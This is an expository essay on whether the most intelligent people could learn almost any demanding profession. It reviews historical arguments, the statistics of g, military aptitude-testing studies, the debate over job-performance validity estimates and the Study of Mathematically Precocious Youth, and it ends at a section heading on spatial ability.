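# Could the smartest people learn almost any demanding job? The evidence, and what it shows about general intelligence

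## What is claimed, and what would follow from it

General intelligence is the supposed capacity that lets a person learn and reason about many unlike subjects. People often make two claims about it together. The learnability claim is that a very able person could, given time, learn almost any one cognitively demanding profession. A very able physicist, for example, could have become a competent barrister or physician instead. The single-capacity conclusion is that this breadth comes from one general capacity rather than many separate ones.

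Psychologists have argued over the single capacity for more than a century, and artificial intelligence researchers have joined the argument because they hope or fear that they will build a machine with the same breadth. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) calls general intelligence a "meta-capability", a capacity that helps in acquiring others. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defines it as the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, "given sufficient time and information", and acknowledges that humans are the only example to study. Whether people really have such a capacity therefore matters to both fields.

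### Five settings of the learnability claim

We can't judge whether the smartest people could learn almost any demanding job until those who defend the claim specify who would learn, which tasks, to what standard, and in how much time. They also need to say whether they mean that one person could learn any one profession or all of them in one lifetime.

| Setting | Modest version | Ambitious version |
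|---|---|---|
| Who | The very best, say one person in 10,000 | The top tenth |
| Which tasks | Work that rests mainly on reading, reasoning and calculation | All demanding work, including surgery, chess and musical performance |
| What standard | A competent working professional | World class |
| How much time | Full training and some years of practice | A few months |
| How many professions | Any one | All of them |

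On the usual IQ scale, which has an average of 100, the top 10 percent starts at about 119, the top 1 percent at about 135 and the top one in 10,000 at about 156. Some intelligence researchers think that anyone above 125, roughly the top 5 percent, could meet the mental demands of almost any occupation. Others think this is true only of people with the very highest scores.

The list of tasks has to be fixed before the test begins. *g, Jobs, and Life* stresses that tasks differ in how much they depend on general ability. A claim that holds for law and accountancy may therefore fail for jazz improvisation. If defenders of the claim can drop every field in which able people do badly, the claim cannot be tested. The time allowed for learning also needs a limit, because defenders could otherwise blame any failure on too little time. A fair limit is the training that a profession normally requires,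 plus a few years of practice.

Any number of people can meet the fixed standard for working in a profession, but being world class depends on ranking above others in the field. The top 1 percent of the world's adults is more than 50 million people, and a field has perhaps a hundred places at the top, so nearly all of those people would fall short of world class however well they learned.

Someone who could learn any one profession may not have time to learn them all. If each takes ten years, a working life of forty-five years has room for only four. The share of people who could learn any profession they chose can also be much lower than the share who could learn each one. Suppose that 90 percent of very able people could learn each of ten professions. If failures are independent across professions, only 35 percent of these people (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times) could learn whichever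 of the ten they chose. If the same people fail in every profession, 90 percent could. A study that tested each profession separately and found 90 percent success in each would not show which case is true.

The version most worth testing is that a person in the top 1 percent or so in intelligence could become competent in almost any profession with long academic training, if they trained for only that one and for the normal period. Employers who hire clever generalists and let them learn the trade on the job are assuming something close to this.

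### Johnson, Galton and James

The idea is older than IQ tests. In *The Life of Cowley* (1779), the English critic Samuel Johnson describes how the poet Abraham Cowley found Spenser's *Faerie Queene* in his mother's window, read it when very young and became a poet for life. Johnson thought people mistake the effect of such accidents for a special gift. He believed true genius was "a mind of large general powers, accidentally determined to some particular direction".

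Johnson's friend James Boswell, in *The Journal of a Tour to the Hebrides*, records a blunter version from Edinburgh on 15 August 1773. When the historian William Robertson remarked that one man had more judgement and another more imagination, Johnson disagreed. He said that "one man has more mind than another" and may direct it as he likes. He thought Newton would have written a fine epic if he had applied himself to poetry, just as a man with vigour can walk east as well as west. Boswell objected that the ground might slope, and that a hare, with its short forelegs, runs best uphill while a dog runs best downhill. Johnson answered that this was a matter of mechanical powers, and that the comparison worked only if the mind was treated as mechanical.

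Neither man had evidence. Newton left no epic. Johnson said he could as easily have applied himself to law as to tragic poetry, but he had lacked the money to study law. The poet Edward Young had taken the opposite view in 1759, writing that there was no such thing in nature as a general genius, because genius meant concentrating the mind's rays on one point.

Francis Galton complained in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that people "lay too much stress on apparent specialities". He thought a man devoted to one pursuit might have succeeded in another, just as a youth in love with a brunette might have fallen for a blonde. On this view, eminent people have wide gifts and succeed by concentrating their effort. Galton's best evidence came from the Cambridge honours lists. In earlier years a few men had been both senior wrangler (first in mathematics) and first in classics. By the 1860s, he wrote,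 the preparation had grown so heavy that no one had time to come first in both, and the best recent double was fourth in mathematics and seventh in classics. This record fits the claim that the most able people could reach the highest standard in any one subject, or a slightly lower standard in two, but it doesn't support the claim that they could master all subjects at once.

The same lists show that "very able" describes a wide range of ability. In one year the senior wrangler scored 7,634 marks out of 17,000 and the man in second place scored 4,123. The last man on the honours list scored 237, which still put him ahead of about 300 other students.

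Two features of Galton's argument weaken it as support for a single capacity. He built zeal and the power of doing "a great deal of very laborious work" into his definition of ability, so a clever person who failed at law from boredom would not count as able in his sense. He even called it almost a contradiction in terms to doubt that able men, so defined, would generally become eminent. He also relied on the regular, bell-shaped spread of ability around an average, yet he conceded that painting, music and statesmanship would each show the same spread with different individuals at the top. A bell curve in every field is what one would expect whether there is one ability or fifty. (The book ranks races as well as individuals, a doctrine that the learnability claim does not need.)

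William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, discussed great careers in a lecture that the Atlantic Monthly printed in October 1880. His main target was the view that environment alone changes societies, but he also criticized Galton. James observed that one day's decision may settle whether a young man enters business or the ministry. If he chooses business, the habits and knowledge of the other career gradually "cease to be reckoned even among his possibilities". In a note on Galton, James doubted that genius always emerges. He thought that Galton, Darwin and the philosopher Herbert Spencer had each happened on a task large and congenial enough to engage all their powers. He saw no reason to think that, had they missed it, they would have found another and become equally great.

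James was disputing a claim about eminence, which he thought requires a fit between a person, a task and a moment. He did not challenge the claim about competence in a single profession. The young man in his example could have done either job, and ruled out the second only by taking the first.

### Standard deviation, correlation and g

Later researchers replaced anecdotes and honours lists with test scores, and their results depend on a few statistical terms.

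The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. In Galton's illustration, 100 Englishmen stand in a row in order of height. The men in the middle are of average height, and the 63rd, 75th, 84th and 90th men mark equal steps of height above them, though fewer and fewer men stand between one step and the next. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 84 percent of people fall below the point one standard deviation above the average, so three of Galton's steps make one standard deviation. IQ tests use a standard deviation of 15. A score of 115, one standard deviation up, is therefore higher than about 84 percent of scores, and a score of 130, two standard deviations up, is higher than about 98 percent.

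A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, from 1 (perfectly) through 0 (not at all) to −1 (perfectly opposed). If five pupils score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in arithmetic and, in the same order, 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 in vocabulary, the correlation is 0.8. When the correlation is 0.5, people who score two standard deviations above the mean on one test score, on average, one standard deviation above it on the other. If mathematical and verbal scores were correlated at that level, outstanding mathematicians would, as a group, be good with words but not outstanding.

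In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on quite different mental tests all correlate positively. Researchers call this the positive manifold, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes it as robust across test batteries, populations and cultures. Spearman proposed that a single underlying variable, called the general factor or g, accounts for what the tests have in common. Suppose vocabulary correlates 0.56 with arithmetic and 0.48 with block puzzles, and arithmetic correlates 0.42 with block puzzles. If g is all that the tests share, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their "loadings", which are each test's own correlation with g. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for block puzzles reproduce all three correlations: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

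Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variation associated with g, here 64, 49 and 36 percent, or about half on average. In real batteries, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the first principal component, which is closely related to g, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance. It therefore leaves much of the difference between people's scores unaccounted for. The calculation also doesn't show what causes the correlations. It produces a g whenever they have the right pattern, and several rival models produce that pattern with no single ability causing it.

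Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when researchers study only people from a narrow band of ability. In the group of five pupils, the correlation between arithmetic and vocabulary drops from 0.8 to 0.5 if only the three with the best arithmetic scores are counted. If ability correlates 0.5 with job performance in the whole population, and a profession admits only the top tenth in ability, the correlation within the profession falls to about 0.23. Professions do select their members, and Hunt (2011) warns that the schools and workplaces that researchers can study are almost never random samples. So a weak correlation between test scores and success among practising surgeons is poor evidence that ability hardly matters for becoming a surgeon.

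### From breadth to a single capacity

With these terms in place, the reasoning from the learnability claim to the single-capacity conclusion looks like this:

1. Very able people could learn most cognitively demanding work.
2. One general capacity explains this better than any rival explanation does.
3. So human intelligence is a single capacity that people can transfer to any subject.

The cleanest test of premise 1 would assign able people to professions at random, train them fully and count the failures. In practice, people pick fields that suit them and selectors turn others away, so a low failure rate among medical students tells us little about how law students would have done in medicine. If many able and willing people failed after full training, that would be evidence against the premise. The evidence would be stronger if the failures followed a weakness in one particular ability,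 such as spatial or verbal ability, that the overall score had hidden. If tests of special aptitude predicted who succeeds much better than general tests do, Boswell would be right that different people are naturally suited to different work.

Premise 2 is an inference to the best explanation, so a rival explanation that fits the evidence equally well would weaken it. One rival is that people have many separate abilities, which tend to be high in the same people. Another is that character matters as well as intellect. If interest and diligence predicted success across fields as well as test scores do, Galton's composite "ability" would have to be split into separate traits, only one of them intellectual. Injuries that destroy one mental ability and spare the rest would be evidence for separate abilities, although a defender of g could reply that these abilities draw on a common resource.

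Claim 3 does not follow from the two premises, which concern only what the ablest people can learn among the jobs that humans already do. Each of those jobs exists because some humans can do it, so they cannot reveal limits common to the whole species. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes this objection. It distinguishes the everyday versatility of an educated adult from the ability of humans to specialise in "any" task, and rejects both as proof of generality because each defines generality in human terms. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has also denied that humans are general. Tasks that are easy for a machine or another animal, but that no human could master with any amount of training, are evidence against 3 but not against 1.

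### Three questions about one word

Step 3 also uses the words "transfer" and "capacity" without separating three questions: why humans learn more than chimpanzees do, why some humans learn more than others, and whether what a person learns in one subject helps in another.

The comparison with chimpanzees concerns what all humans share. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* notes that humans settled deserts, tundra, tropical forests and oceanic islands, none of them much like the savannah where the species evolved. Something in the human brain makes that possible, perhaps one mechanism and perhaps a dozen. The general factor, g, cannot identify it, because g is derived from correlations between test scores, which depend on differences between people. A faculty that every human had in exactly equal measure would not show up in those correlations, however much it mattered. *The Rise and Fall of G in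 AGI* mentions evidence of a g factor in mice, which have not spread by engineering as humans have, so a species can have a g factor without anything like human breadth. Human breadth and g may still be loosely linked. If all humans rely on some common learning machinery, and its quality varies from person to person, we would expect scores on different tests to correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold.

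Whether learning one subject helps with another is a separate question. Johnson's vigorous man can walk east or west, but walking east doesn't bring him closer to anywhere in the west. Suppose Anna needs 2,000 hours to learn accountancy and 2,000 to learn programming, while Ben needs 4,000 for each. Suppose too that learning accountancy doesn't reduce the time Anna needs for programming. She still learns both faster than Ben, as a high-g person should, and could enter either profession. A failed transfer experiment would therefore not affect the learnability claim. It would count against a stronger version of the single-capacity conclusion, that studying one subject trains the general capacity itself. If studying did that, learning accountancy should have reduced the time Anna needed for programming.

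## One aptitude test for many jobs: the US armed forces

The US armed forces come closer than most civilian employers to an experiment no one has run, which is to assign able people to professions at random and count how many fail. They give every applicant the same test, place recruits in jobs as different as cook, aircraft mechanic and radar technician, train them from the beginning and grade the results. Their records are the largest body of evidence on whether a single test predicts how well people learn different kinds of work.

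### How the services test and place recruits

The test is the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, or ASVAB. In the 1980s it had ten parts: general science, arithmetic reasoning, word knowledge, paragraph comprehension, numerical operations, coding speed, auto and shop information, mathematics knowledge, mechanical comprehension and electronics information. The verbal and mathematical parts now make up a score called the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which ranks applicants against a national sample of young people and determines whether they may enlist. Federal law bars anyone below the 10th percentile and limits how many recruits may score between the 10th and the 30th.

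The services use scores on other combinations of the same parts to decide which jobs a recruit may enter. The Air Force has used four of these combinations, for mechanical, administrative, general and electronics work. The job a recruit gets also depends on the recruit's wishes and the current vacancies.

Placing people this way assumes that they have different aptitudes for different jobs. If they do, the mechanical score should predict success better than the administrative score among mechanics, and worse among clerks. Psychologists call a selection test's correlation with later success in training or work its validity. If one general score has nearly the same validity in every job, matching scores to jobs adds little.

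### Ree and Earles on 82 Air Force jobs

Malcolm Ree and James Earles, who worked at an Air Force laboratory in Texas, measured how much specific abilities add to general ability in predicting success in training. Their *Differential Validity of a Differential Aptitude Test* describes two studies of military technical training. Their better-known 1991 article, *Predicting Training Success: Not Much More than g*, covers 78,041 recruits who trained for 82 jobs.

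Ree and Earles used principal component analysis to separate general from specific ability. This method finds the weighted sum of the ten test scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible, and they took this sum as their measure of g, the general factor. The method also produces nine other sums, all uncorrelated with g and with each other. Together, these nine represented everything specific that the tests measured, such as knowledge of car engines or speed at clerical coding. Ree and Earles predicted each recruit's final course grade from g alone, and then from g and the nine other sums together.

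Adding the nine specific measures to g typically raised the correlation with course grades by only about 0.02. If g alone correlated 0.74 with grades, adding them would raise the correlation to about 0.76 and the share of variation explained from 55 to 58 percent. Ree and Earles also tested whether predicting grades from g required a different formula for each job. The 82 formulas differed by more than chance, but one common formula predicted grades almost as well. In 1994 they and Mark Teachout repeated the analysis with hands-on tests of job performance for about a thousand airmen in seven jobs, and the gain from specific abilities was again about 0.02. Ree and Carretta concluded in *Thirty years of research on general and specific abilities* (2022) that specific abilities add "little or no incremental validity".

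The method favours g because it assigns whatever the ten tests share to g. The specific measures keep only the remainder, which also contains most of the random error. The ASVAB of the 1980s also had no separate spatial test and no test of hand control, so we can learn little from the result about jobs that depend on either. The result is still strong evidence against the idea that clerks and mechanics need different kinds of mental ability to learn their jobs, at least for the classroom part.

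### Project 100,000

Ree and Earles could study only people whom the services had accepted. But during the Vietnam War, the services deliberately lowered the entrance standard. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, announced Project 100,000 in August 1966, and it ran until the end of 1971. Estimates of the number of men admitted under the project range from 320,000 to 354,000. Most had AFQT scores between the 10th and 30th percentiles that would previously have kept them out, and a small share had medical conditions that doctors could correct.

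McNamara reported that 96 percent of these men completed basic training, compared with 98 percent of other recruits. But roughly one in ten failed the courses for particular jobs, more than double the usual rate, and many needed extra or repeated instruction. The services sent a large share of them into infantry and other jobs with short training, so the completion rates would probably have been lower if the men had gone into the same mix of jobs as everyone else.

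Researchers disagree about what became of the men afterwards. William Beusse, who studied them for the Air Force in 1974, found that they had better jobs and pay than similar men who had not served. Janice Laurence and Peter Ramsberger used interviews from the 1980s in *Low-Aptitude Men in the Military* (1991) and found the veterans no better off than comparable civilians, and worse off on some measures. Neither study could assign men to serve at random, so the answer depends heavily on which civilians one regards as comparable. Thomas Sticht and colleagues argued in *Cast-off Youth* (1987) that most of the men had served satisfactorily and that better teaching would have helped the rest. Hamilton Gregory, a veteran who trained beside some of them, wrote in *McNamara's Folly* (2015) that 5,478 died in service, a rate about three times that of other troops. Their death rate reflects where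 the army sent them as well as how well they could learn.

*Intelligence matters more than you think for career success* describes a smaller civilian case at a Pennsylvania steel plant. Until 1978 the plant gave its apprenticeships to the applicants who scored highest on a general ability test. It then switched to a test that most people passed and chose among those who passed by seniority. After the switch, apprentices learned less, took longer and dropped out more often. This evidence compares one plant before and after the switch, and other things may have changed too.

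Both cases suggest that very low general ability makes many jobs hard to learn, and that most men near the 20th percentile can still finish a short course for a simpler job. Because both concern the lower and middle parts of the ability range, neither is evidence about what a person in the top 1 percent could learn.

### Civilian work: from 0.51 to 0.31

For civilian jobs, psychologists have most often quoted Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 estimate that general ability tests have a validity of 0.51 for job performance. It came from their summary of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, for 19 ways of choosing employees. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021; in print 2022) reduced the estimate to 0.31. Most of the difference comes from one statistical correction.

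| Stage of the calculation | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation in the studies | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| After allowing for unreliable performance ratings | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| After allowing for range restriction | 0.51 | no correction, so 0.31 |

The starting figures differ because Schmidt and Hunter used only the medium-complexity jobs in an older set of government studies, while Sackett and colleagues used all the jobs in those studies and added 264 later studies from the same programme, as well as European and British data.

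Both teams then corrected for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings. Hunter assumed that two supervisors' ratings of the same workers correlate at only about 0.60. A test cannot predict the random part of a rating, so researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of 0.60, about 0.775. This raises the correlation from 0.28 to 0.36.

Next comes the correction for range restriction, because a firm's employees usually differ less in ability than its applicants did. Its size depends on U, the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by that among employees. If r is the correlation among employees, the usual formula for the correlation among applicants is

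U × r ÷ √(1 + r² × (U² − 1)).

If r is 0.36 and U is 1.5, the numerator is 0.54 and the denominator is about 1.08, which gives 0.50. The published figure is 0.51.

The result therefore depends on where the 1.5 came from. Hunter had no scores for applicants, so he pooled the scores of employees from all the jobs in the data and used this pool to represent the applicants to each job. Scores within a single job had on average about two-thirds of the pool's standard deviation, and 1 divided by 0.67 is 1.5. But people who apply to be bookkeepers have more similar scores than workers as a whole, even before an employer chooses among them.

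Sackett and colleagues also make a stronger objection, that no employer in these studies had used the test in hiring. Most of the studies were concurrent, meaning that they tested people who already held the job rather than applicants. The employers had chosen their staff in some other way, perhaps by interview, which narrows the spread of test scores only to the extent that interview ratings correlate with test scores. If a firm hires the better half of its applicants by a method that correlates 0.5 with the test, the standard deviation of test scores falls from 1 to 0.92, and the correction is under 10 percent. Lowering the standard deviation to Hunter's 0.67 would require a correlation of about 0.93, or more than 0.8 if the firm hired only the top tenth. The highest correlations that Sackett and colleagues could find between ability tests and other hiring methods were around 0.5.

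The 264 later studies provide a check because their design was much the same. The standard deviation among employees in those studies was 0.94 times the unrestricted figure, so U was only 1.06. Using that value in the formula raises 0.36 to 0.38.

The same kind of error had a large effect in a 2003 European meta-analysis. The meta-analysis had information on range restriction for about a sixth of its studies but used it to correct the results of all of them, although 78 percent had tested existing employees. The correction raised the estimate from 0.40 to 0.62.

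Sackett and colleagues accept that leaving out the correction probably makes 0.31 slightly too low. They get 0.36 when they assume less reliable ratings and the most restriction they find plausible. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, now rank first in their table at 0.42.

### The replies

Before Sackett, estimates had been rising. In 2006 Hunter, Schmidt and Le argued that earlier meta-analyses had corrected too little and so underestimated the correlation between general ability and job performance by about 25 percent. Defenders of the higher figures have since disputed Sackett's lower estimate on several grounds.

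*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) objects to a blanket rule against correcting concurrent studies. It points out that earlier research put the standard deviation of ability scores among employees at around 0.70 of that among applicants, close to Hunter's figure. It also cites large reviews in which concurrent and predictive studies gave roughly equal correlations, which would be odd if only the predictive ones had serious range restriction. It proposes correcting with the standard deviation from national applicant norms, reduced by about 10 percent because the applicants for any one job are more alike. In *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) complain that Sackett's reasoning was "conceptual" where it needed data.

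Sackett's side replied in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they favour correction whenever the necessary information exists. It usually doesn't, because the original studies rarely record how the firm chose its staff. Steel and Fariborzi (2024) support part of the criticism in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*. They trace overprediction to researchers using national norms when they should have used data from recent, local applicants.

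Another reply is that the correlation depends on how performance is measured. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* reports that in Project A, a large US Army study of the 1980s, general ability correlated only 0.15 with a factor drawn from supervisors' and peers' ratings, but 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency, both after correction for range restriction. The second figure was 0.47 before that correction, so the gap doesn't depend on the correction, which is disputed. Ratings reflect helpfulness, appearance and the supervisor's mood as well as skill. Tests of skill are the better measure of whether able people can learn a job, and general ability correlates with them much more strongly than 0.31 suggests.

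Newer data give an even lower rating-based estimate. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* pools 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and arrives at 0.22 after correcting for unreliable ratings and, in predictive studies, for range restriction. In September 2025, Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues restated the case for using the tests in hiring and admissions in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

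Sackett's criticism seems right for an employer choosing among applicants. But when we ask whether a brilliant physicist could have become a barrister, we are comparing her with people in general, most of whom never apply for such work. The whole population varies more in ability than any set of applicants. Hunter's pool of all workers was a poor stand-in for the applicants to one job, but it is closer to the population relevant to the learnability claim. The validity for that population is therefore probably higher than 0.31, though nobody has measured it by training a random sample of people.

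### Trainee pilots and air traffic controllers

Courses that choose their trainees carefully and still fail many of them are a harder test. Robert Thorndike described the clearest example in 1949. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces sent about a thousand men to pilot training whatever their test scores. The combined selection score correlated 0.64 with success in training across the whole group, but only 0.18 among the 136 men who would have met the standard later in force. For a test of mechanical principles, the correlation dropped from 0.44 to 0.03. Thorndike warned, in a passage quoted by Oh and colleagues, that selection becomes "a very substantial matter where a high standard of selectivity exists". Selecting on the test score itself, as the later standard did, narrows the range of scores far more than hiring by interview does.

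The Air Force now requires pilot candidates to have a degree and pass an officers' aptitude test, yet perhaps 10% to 25% of them don't complete training, depending on the year. The share has been higher in air traffic control. In the 1980s, fewer than 10% of applicants scored well enough to have a real chance of a place at the Federal Aviation Administration's academy, and around 40% of those who entered failed or withdrew. The academy designed that course to screen people out, so the rate partly reflects policy. In recent years, about a third of the academy's trainees have not completed their training.

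Specific abilities may explain some of these failures. Olea and Ree (1994) applied the method of the 82-job study to about 4,000 trainee pilots and 1,400 trainee navigators. Specific measures added about 0.02 to the prediction for navigators but 0.08 for pilots. Most of the gain for pilots came from tests of aviation knowledge and of reading cockpit instruments. Candidates can learn about aviation, and their knowledge may also reflect a long-standing interest, so the knowledge test is weak evidence for an inborn gift. But reading instruments is partly a spatial skill, because it involves working out an aircraft's position in space from a set of dials.

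In *A Path Model of U.S. Air Force Pilot Training and Its Antecedents*, Ree, Carretta and Teachout related aptitude scores to classroom grades and performance on check flights. In their model, g helped trainees mainly by helping them acquire knowledge, which then helped them fly. Earlier knowledge of aviation directly improved performance on the first check flights.

Monica Martinussen's 1996 meta-analysis of pilot selection is less favourable to g. Tests of general intelligence correlated about 0.16 with pilot performance, while more specific cognitive tests and tests of coordination each correlated about 0.24. Combining those two kinds of test raised the correlation to 0.37. These figures are uncorrected, and pilots have usually been screened for general ability already, which lowers the correlation for intelligence more than for coordination. Even so, an air force that has already chosen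 clever candidates gains something by testing how well they can track a moving target. The US Air Force does this and also counts previous flying hours.

None of these studies separates the failures by cause. Some trainees leave because of airsickness, some because they lose interest, and some because they can't divide their attention fast enough. But the failure rates are too high to support the claim that any able and willing person could learn any demanding job, including flying and controlling aircraft, in the normal training time. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about professions that rest on long academic study, where slow learners can reread the material.

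### Faster learning and expert standard

Ree and Earles found that a general score predicts who learns faster in every one of 82 jobs, but this doesn't show that high scorers could reach expert standard in all of them. A correlation measures how people rank against one another. If instructors took 30 points off every grade in the radar course, the correlation between grades and g would stay the same, though half the class might now fail. So g could predict progress equally well in two professions even if nearly every able person could master one and almost none could master the other.

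Ability predicts even people's rank in performance only roughly. The table below shows the expected performance of a person at the 99th percentile of ability, and their chance of doing worse than the average person in the comparison group. Both are calculated on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve and that ability and performance have a straight-line relation.

| Estimate | Validity | Expected performance, in standard deviations above average | Chance of performing below average |
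|---|---|---|---|
| *A Contemporary Look* | 0.22 | 0.5 | 30 percent |
| Sackett and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.7 | 22 percent |
| Schmidt and Hunter | 0.51 | 1.2 | 8 percent |

People who perform below average may still be competent, and boredom or a bad manager may explain part of the shortfall. The smartest people have much better odds in training. *Intelligence matters more than you think for career success* cites a validity of about 0.74 for the amount people learn in job training, whatever the level of the job. With a validity that high, their chance of learning less than average drops below 1 percent, although the 0.74 includes corrections of the kind Sackett disputes.

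The straight line is an assumption for the highest occupations. The same article describes a review of 174 studies with 36,614 people that found no more departures from a straight line than chance would produce, but the review covered the highest and lowest occupations poorly. Most of the enlisted courses last weeks or months and prepare people for a first posting, so earning a good grade in one demands far less than meeting the standard of a consultant surgeon.

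Each airman in the 82-job study trained for only one job, so the records also don't show whether the same people would have done well in the others. With a validity of 0.74, g doesn't explain about 45 percent of the variation in grades. Some of that variation may come from diligence, which a person would bring to any course, and some from a knack for one kind of work that the ASVAB doesn't measure. To separate the two, the Air Force would have had to send the same recruits through several unrelated courses and check whether those who did worse than their scores predicted in one also did so in the others.

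## Gifted children followed into adulthood: the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

The claim that the smartest people could learn almost any demanding job is mainly about the top 1 percent, and military records cover few such people. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) has followed thousands of them from about age 12, some to age 50. Most trained for only one career, as the airmen did, but they chose it themselves, after researchers had measured their mathematical and verbal abilities separately.

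### A university entrance test at age 12

Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, started the study in 1971. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) describe a planned 50-year project with five cohorts and more than 6,000 participants. David Lubinski and Stanley's former student Camilla Benbow took over after Stanley retired. They moved the study to Vanderbilt University in 1998, according to Nature (2016).

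The researchers invited pupils who had scored in the top few percent on their schools' routine tests to take the SAT, an American university entrance test for 17-year-olds. It has a mathematical and a verbal part, each marked from 200 to 800. The ablest children nearly all get close to full marks on a test meant for 12-year-olds, so it can't rank them. On the SAT, their scores spread out about as widely as those of ordinary university applicants.

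| Cohort | Years of testing | Rarity for their age | Mathematical cut-off | Verbal cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1972–74 | Top 1 percent | 390 | 370 |
| 2 | 1976–79 | Top 0.5 percent | 500 | 430 |
| 3 | 1980–83 | Top 1 in 10,000 | 700 | 630 |

A child needed to reach only one of the two cut-offs. At this age a verbal score of 630 is as rare as a mathematical score of 700, so a child with the same score on both parts is stronger verbally than mathematically, relative to other children of that age.

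The first two cohorts answered surveys at about 18, 23, 33 and 50. Noreen et al. (2025) give response rates of 77 and 82 percent at 33, and an average of 73 percent at 50, which is high for such a long study. But the participants are not a random sample of able children. Most in these two cohorts were white and came from Maryland or nearby states, and all had families willing to enter them for an extra exam. Their careers also reflect help as well as ability, since some received special teaching, and Benbow told Schweizer Monat, a Swiss magazine, that teenagers who get it tend to do better decades later.

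Some of the children may also have lost their lead. Petrova (2026), in *Early giftedness rarely lasts into adulthood, large developmental study finds*, reports on separate research in which children with very high early scores rarely kept them, because ability changed a good deal before it settled in adolescence. SMPY tested children at 12, later than many gifted programmes do but still early enough for their ability to change somewhat.

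### What the top 1 in 10,000 went on to do

*Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) traced 320 members of the third cohort, 253 of them men. The participants had answered a survey at about age 33, and five years later the researchers searched online for their jobs, patents, publications and awards.

By then 142 of them (44 percent) had a doctorate, counting degrees in medicine and law. The figure is about 2 percent for Americans in general and 23 percent for people in the top 1 percent of ability. Forty-nine (15 percent) held patents, compared with about 1 percent of Americans. Eleven percent had tenured (permanent) university posts, most of them at research-intensive universities.

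The group included 19 physicians, among them a neurosurgeon, a heart and chest surgeon and a transplant surgeon. It also included 14 lawyers, 14 company founders and many software engineers. Kell and colleagues' list of job titles includes one chief executive, eight vice presidents and an adviser to the US president, though they don't calculate the share of the group in senior posts. The list also includes a gunnery sergeant in the Marines and a regional director of a chauffeur service.

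Some of the totals in the paper come mostly from a few people. One participant accounts for 500 of the group's 872 musical productions, and seven participants received more than three-quarters of the grant money.

High scorers as a group clearly succeed in a very wide range of demanding work, but the list of jobs would look the same if half of them could only have been engineers and the other half only lawyers. The eight people who earned both a research doctorate and a degree in medicine or law are more direct evidence, but nobody recorded how many others tried this and gave up. The 56 percent without doctorates don't count as failures either, because we can't tell whether someone could have learned a career they never attempted. Noreen et al. report that some members of the earlier cohorts were working part-time or raising children full-time at 50.

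The scores themselves are better evidence about a single capacity. One exceptional score was enough to qualify, but 94 percent of the 320 had both scores in the top 1 percent for their age. If mathematical and verbal ability were unrelated, only about 1 percent of them would have. The earlier screening on school tests can't explain the difference, because even if it had admitted only children in the top 3 percent in both subjects, the figure would have risen to just a third. So the positive manifold is still strong among people chosen for one extreme score.

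### Ability tilt

Most of these children were still better at one subject than the other. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, asked whether this imbalance predicted what the children would go on to achieve. For each of 2,409 people from the first three cohorts, they calculated an ability level, which is the sum of the mathematical and verbal scores, and an ability tilt, which is the mathematical score minus the verbal score. Level and tilt were almost uncorrelated (0.02), but this is a result of arithmetic rather than a finding about the mind, because the sum and difference of two scores are always uncorrelated when both scores are equally spread out.

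Park's (2007) thesis, based on the same data, gives the average childhood scores of people who later reached various positions. The table lists the mathematical score first, and the last column shows how many points further the science group tilted towards mathematics.

| Later achievement | Sciences | Humanities | Difference in tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's or master's degree only | 575, 450 | 551, 497 | 71 |
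| Research doctorate | 642, 499 | 553, 572 | 162 |
| Tenure-track post, top 50 university | 697, 534 | 591, 557 | 129 |
| Tenure-track post, other university | 659, 478 | 550, 566 | 197 |
| Patent (sciences) or literary work (humanities) | 626, 471 | 561, 567 | 161 |

The science and humanities groups did not differ reliably in ability level, but they differed in tilt in every comparison. The gap was 0.71 standard deviations for people who stopped at a bachelor's or master's degree, 1.62 for university posts and 1.67 for patents against literary works. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 1.67 means that a randomly chosen patent holder tilted more towards mathematics than a randomly chosen author about 88 percent of the time. For the people with ordinary degrees, the figure is 69 percent. (For doctorates the thesis prints 0.63, but the average scores imply about 1.6, so this looks like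 a misprint.)

Some groups are small, with only 34 people taking humanities doctorates and 18 holding science posts at top universities. Park also compared only the two ends of the range of fields, leaving out biology, the health sciences, the social sciences and business. In the data on the top 1 in 10,000, people with law degrees fell between the scientists and the humanities graduates. Tilt may therefore matter less for a physicist who might have become a barrister than for one who might have become a novelist.

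### Spatial ability

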